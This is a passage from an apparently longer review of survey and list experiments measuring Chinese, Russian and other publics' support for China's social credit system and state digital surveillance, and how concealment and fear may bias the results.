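Ping Xu and colleagues ran an experiment on the social credit system (SCS) with 1,600 people in China. They varied whether participants read about the SCS as Western media present it or as Chinese media do, and whether the text said it monitors financial or social behaviour. Participants who read the Western version supported the SCS less when the text was about social behaviour, but the Western version made no clear difference when the text was about financial behaviour.

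A critical description lowered support again, in a sample twice as large. But participants did not simply follow whatever a critical text suggested. They probably found a blacklist of people who don't pay their debts reasonable, whoever described it. A summary from the authors' department, University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026), reports that support falls "mainly" when the SCS monitors social behaviour, and especially under Western framing. That wording is compatible with some unease about social monitoring even when Chinese media describe it.

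The result is less informative about political punishment. Western media often portray the SCS as repressive surveillance, but a Western-style text may also differ from a Chinese one in tone or in how much it discusses privacy, and any of these differences could have put participants off.

If the finding holds more widely, the SCS has probably become less vulnerable to foreign criticism as the central government has turned its attention from citizens to companies.

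### Punishing protest in five countries

The closest match to the student experiment was carried out in Russia. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, had interviewers phone 2,462 people in October 2022 and describe an imaginary state data archive. The archive would make dealings with officials easier and, when linked to sources such as cameras, help to find and prosecute people who break the law. The control group heard only this description. A second group also heard that someone could be banned from public transport for breaking a playground bench, a third heard that someone could be banned for joining an unauthorised protest, and a fourth heard both examples.

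Approval was 70.1 percent in the control group and barely lower, at 67.3 percent, when the offender had broken a bench, but it fell to 45.9 percent when the offender had protested. Because the punishment was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the offence. As in the student experiment, though, only the ordinary offender did any damage, so the offences differed in more than their politics.

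Approval among those who heard both examples was 59.6 percent, so adding the example of the vandal reversed more than half of the drop. This matches the survey experiment on censorship, in which people were more supportive when they learned about non-political as well as political censorship.

This drop of 24 percentage points, like the fall that Rieger and colleagues found, isn't directly comparable with the students' 12 percent. Average support in Russia on the four-point answer scale fell by about 9 percent.

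Karpa and Rochlitz repeated the test online with about 1,000 people in each of four countries: Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. The protest text clearly lowered support in the first three. In the United States the drop was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because support rose among people aged 60 and over who read about the protester.

These results make the students' reaction more believable, since people in very different political systems respond in much the same way. But they do not support the idea that information control explains high approval. Estonia and Germany have free media, and the researchers had invented the system, so nobody could have known how officials would use it. The drop shows that many people dislike political punishment when they hear of it, but it does not show whether someone has kept them from hearing of it.

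Russians who got their news mainly from state-controlled media were more favourable in every group, but the protest text did not affect them more than it did people who relied on online media. Among the Chinese students, those who used only state media had reacted more strongly. The findings are compatible because the system presented to the Russians was imaginary, so users of state media and users of online media had the same amount to learn about it.

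### Cameras and phones

In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran the same experiment on two separate groups of internet users in China, of 1,049 and 1,084 people, in March and April 2023. Most were young, with an average age of about 30. All first read that digital surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. The control group read only this. The others also read that the state uses the technology to track citizens' daily activities (mass monitoring), that it uses it against dissenters (targeted repression), or both.

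Participants then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The scale had no neutral option, because people can use one to avoid a sensitive question. The table combines the two samples and shows the average rating of each measure and how far each text lowered it compared with the control group.

| Measure | Average rating | Monitoring text | Repression text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
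| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone location | 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use | 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

All the drops except the first are too large to attribute to chance. Chen and Zhan report somewhat bigger effects for the combined text: 4 percent for public cameras, 5.4 percent for residential ones, 11.6 percent for location tracking and 12.6 percent for the analysis of phone use. Their model adjusts for respondents' traits and leaves out 481 people with missing answers. In both sets of figures, the texts reduced support for phone surveillance more than support for cameras, and phone surveillance was much less popular to begin with.

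The evidence here that repression bothers people more than being watched is weak. The repression text lowered ratings more than the monitoring text did on every measure, which fits the students' dislike of political punishment, but the differences are small. In the second sample, the two texts had almost the same effect on three of the four measures.

The repression text described officials who used Covid health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their bank accounts, and cameras to monitor homeowners who were collectively defending their property rights. Chen and Zhan took these cases from state media such as *People's Daily*, partly to ensure the information was authentic. State media therefore do sometimes report the abuse of digital tools, though they almost never did in their coverage of social credit.

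These incidents were widely known, so some participants must have already heard of them. For them, the text worked as a reminder. It may also have changed whom they blamed, because the incidents involved local governments, while the text said that "the state" had used the technology to suppress dissent. A person who had blamed the health code affair on a few bad officials could have come to think less of the whole system without learning any new facts.

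### An invented citizen and real policy

The largest of the Chinese experiments found the least change in attitudes to real policy. A survey company recruited the 4,507 participants online in June and July 2023. They all read about Xiao Zhang, an ordinary person who goes to work, shops and depends on a phone. The control group read only this, while the other participants read versions that added surveillance, censorship or both. The texts appear in Guo and Kostka's *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*.

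Surveillance and censorship could each be public or personal. Under public surveillance, cameras record everyone in streets and stations, while under personal surveillance the authorities record Xiao Zhang's payments, journeys and chats. Public censorship makes websites Xiao Zhang used to visit unavailable, while personal censorship removes Xiao Zhang's posts. Combining three versions of surveillance (none, public, personal) with three of censorship produced nine groups of about 500 people each.

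Participants imagined themselves as Xiao Zhang and said how far they would understand, accept, be satisfied with and support the situation. They then answered the same four questions about the Chinese government's actual use of digital technology to collect and manage information. Each set of answers gives a score from 4 to 20.

Six of the eight texts clearly lowered the score for Xiao Zhang's situation, by up to 0.87 points from 14.7 in the control group. Only the text about personal surveillance without censorship clearly lowered the score for real policy, by 0.54 points from 15.0.

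The result for Xiao Zhang is less impressive than it looks. The control group rated an ordinary life with a phone, while the other participants rated the same life with the authorities reading the chats or deleting the posts, so their lower ratings are hardly surprising. The ratings show that people dislike being watched and censored, but not that reading about surveillance and censorship changes their opinion of government policy. The second set of questions tests that, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

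The groups were large enough to reveal an effect like the students'. A 12 percent drop would be about 1.8 points, and even allowing for the margin of error, the strongest effect on real policy was less than a point. A more likely reason for the difference is that nobody in these stories is punished for an opinion. The question about real policy also covered five to ten years of government programmes, and one short story about a stranger may not change such a general view.

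Guo and Kostka offer two other explanations for the gap between the two sets of answers. One is preference falsification, where people may criticise an imaginary situation but give a safer answer about their own government. The other is rationalisation, where people who have to live with surveillance may persuade themselves that it is aimed at others or that there is no point in worrying. One interviewee said that only criminals would mind. Preference falsification would mean that the texts changed opinions that participants then hid, while rationalisation would mean that the texts changed their opinions little.

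Across the nine groups, scores for real policy averaged 4.9 percent higher than scores for Xiao Zhang, which the researchers take as a sign of moderate self-censorship. About half of this gap was present in the control group, where Xiao Zhang faced neither surveillance nor censorship. Rating government data collection above an ordinary day is odd, and caution is a plausible reason for it. The rest of the gap appeared because the texts made Xiao Zhang's life worse, an effect that doesn't require respondents to be afraid.

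### Asking without asking directly

A list experiment lets people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it. In one Chinese survey, interviewers asked a randomly chosen half of respondents how many of four groups they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. The other half heard the same list with county or district officials added. Respondents gave only a number, so nobody could tell whether a particular person trusted the officials. The two halves should trust the first four groups equally, so any difference between their averages must come from the fifth. If the averages were 2.80 and 3.03, for example, about 23 percent of people would trust the officials.

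That is close to the real result of 23.4 percent, which Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) report in *The shadow of social desirability bias*. When a similar survey asked about the officials directly a year earlier, 37.8 percent expressed trust.

The gap was wider in two online surveys by researchers at the University of Southern California in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each. About 95 percent of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list version put support between 65 and 70 percent. Support for China's system of government was more than 85 percent in the direct version and just over 50 percent in the list version. When asked directly, only 8 percent of those who said they would not protest gave fear of the consequences as the reason, but the list version suggested that fear kept nearly 40 percent of all respondents from protesting.

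Other list experiments in China have found less concealment, and at least one found none. Some people misunderstand the task in these experiments, and others may still hide their views because the longer list makes its purpose obvious. Li and colleagues also cite research from Russia suggesting that list experiments can exaggerate concealment by making trust in Vladimir Putin look lower than it is.

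None of these lists included social credit, which is probably a less dangerous subject than Xi Jinping. Even if Kostka's respondents had overstated their approval by 25 percentage points, roughly the average gap in the 2020 surveys, true approval would have been 55 percent instead of 80, still a majority.

### How fear could change the size of the effect

An experiment is less exposed to this problem than an opinion poll. If students in every group overstate their support by a point, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But a text about repression may change how honestly people answer.

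A student who reads about a punished critic learns, or remembers, that criticism can be dangerous. She may then support the SCS less but exaggerate her support more, in which case the experiment understates how much her support fell. Students who give the safe answer whatever they read also hide part of the drop. If a fifth of students do this and the rest answer truthfully, an average drop of 1.25 points in real support will appear as a drop of 1 point.

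Fear could also make the effect look too large. If many students already disliked the SCS but kept quiet, a text that made criticism seem safer would lower their ratings even though they had not changed their minds.

There is some evidence that fear did not play a large role. In the study with Xiao Zhang, the negative emotions that rose most were generally helplessness, disgust and anger. Support also fell not only in Russia but in Estonia and Germany, where people have little reason to hide their views from a pollster. But neither finding shows how much a text about a punished critic would frighten a Chinese student.

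Chen and Zhan tried to measure self-censorship by counting how much more often people chose "don't know" or "hard to say" on sensitive questions than on harmless ones. Adjusting for this did not change their results. But the check only detects people who avoid answering. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that better-off and better-educated Chinese are less likely to skip a sensitive question but more likely to answer it untruthfully.

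This matters even more for findings that don't come from random assignment. Li and colleagues tested the widely held view that welfare programmes increase trust in local officials. People with health insurance or a pension expressed more trust when asked directly, but the positive link disappeared in the list experiment. The direction of such an error is hard to predict, because it depends on whether the people who benefit from a policy are also the ones who hide their real opinions. Earlier studies have reached different conclusions about who does this, including how it varies with age.

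The same uncertainty applies to the link between state media and support for social credit. The link is weaker than it looks if people who follow state media hide their doubts more than others do, and stronger if readers of foreign news hide theirs more.

Concealment could also help explain why educated people approved most in Kostka's survey. But in the 2020 list experiments, college-educated people still supported the party more than people with little schooling did, so their support is probably not just caution.

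The obvious next step would be to combine the two methods by telling a random half of participants about political punishment, then measuring everyone's support for social credit with a list. None of the experiments described here did this, and the large sample it would need helps to explain why. Even with more than 12,000 respondents, the list estimate of trust in local officials had a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points. If the same number of people were split between those who had read the text about punishment and those who had not, the margin for the difference between the two groups would be about 10 points. With 750 students, it would be around 40.
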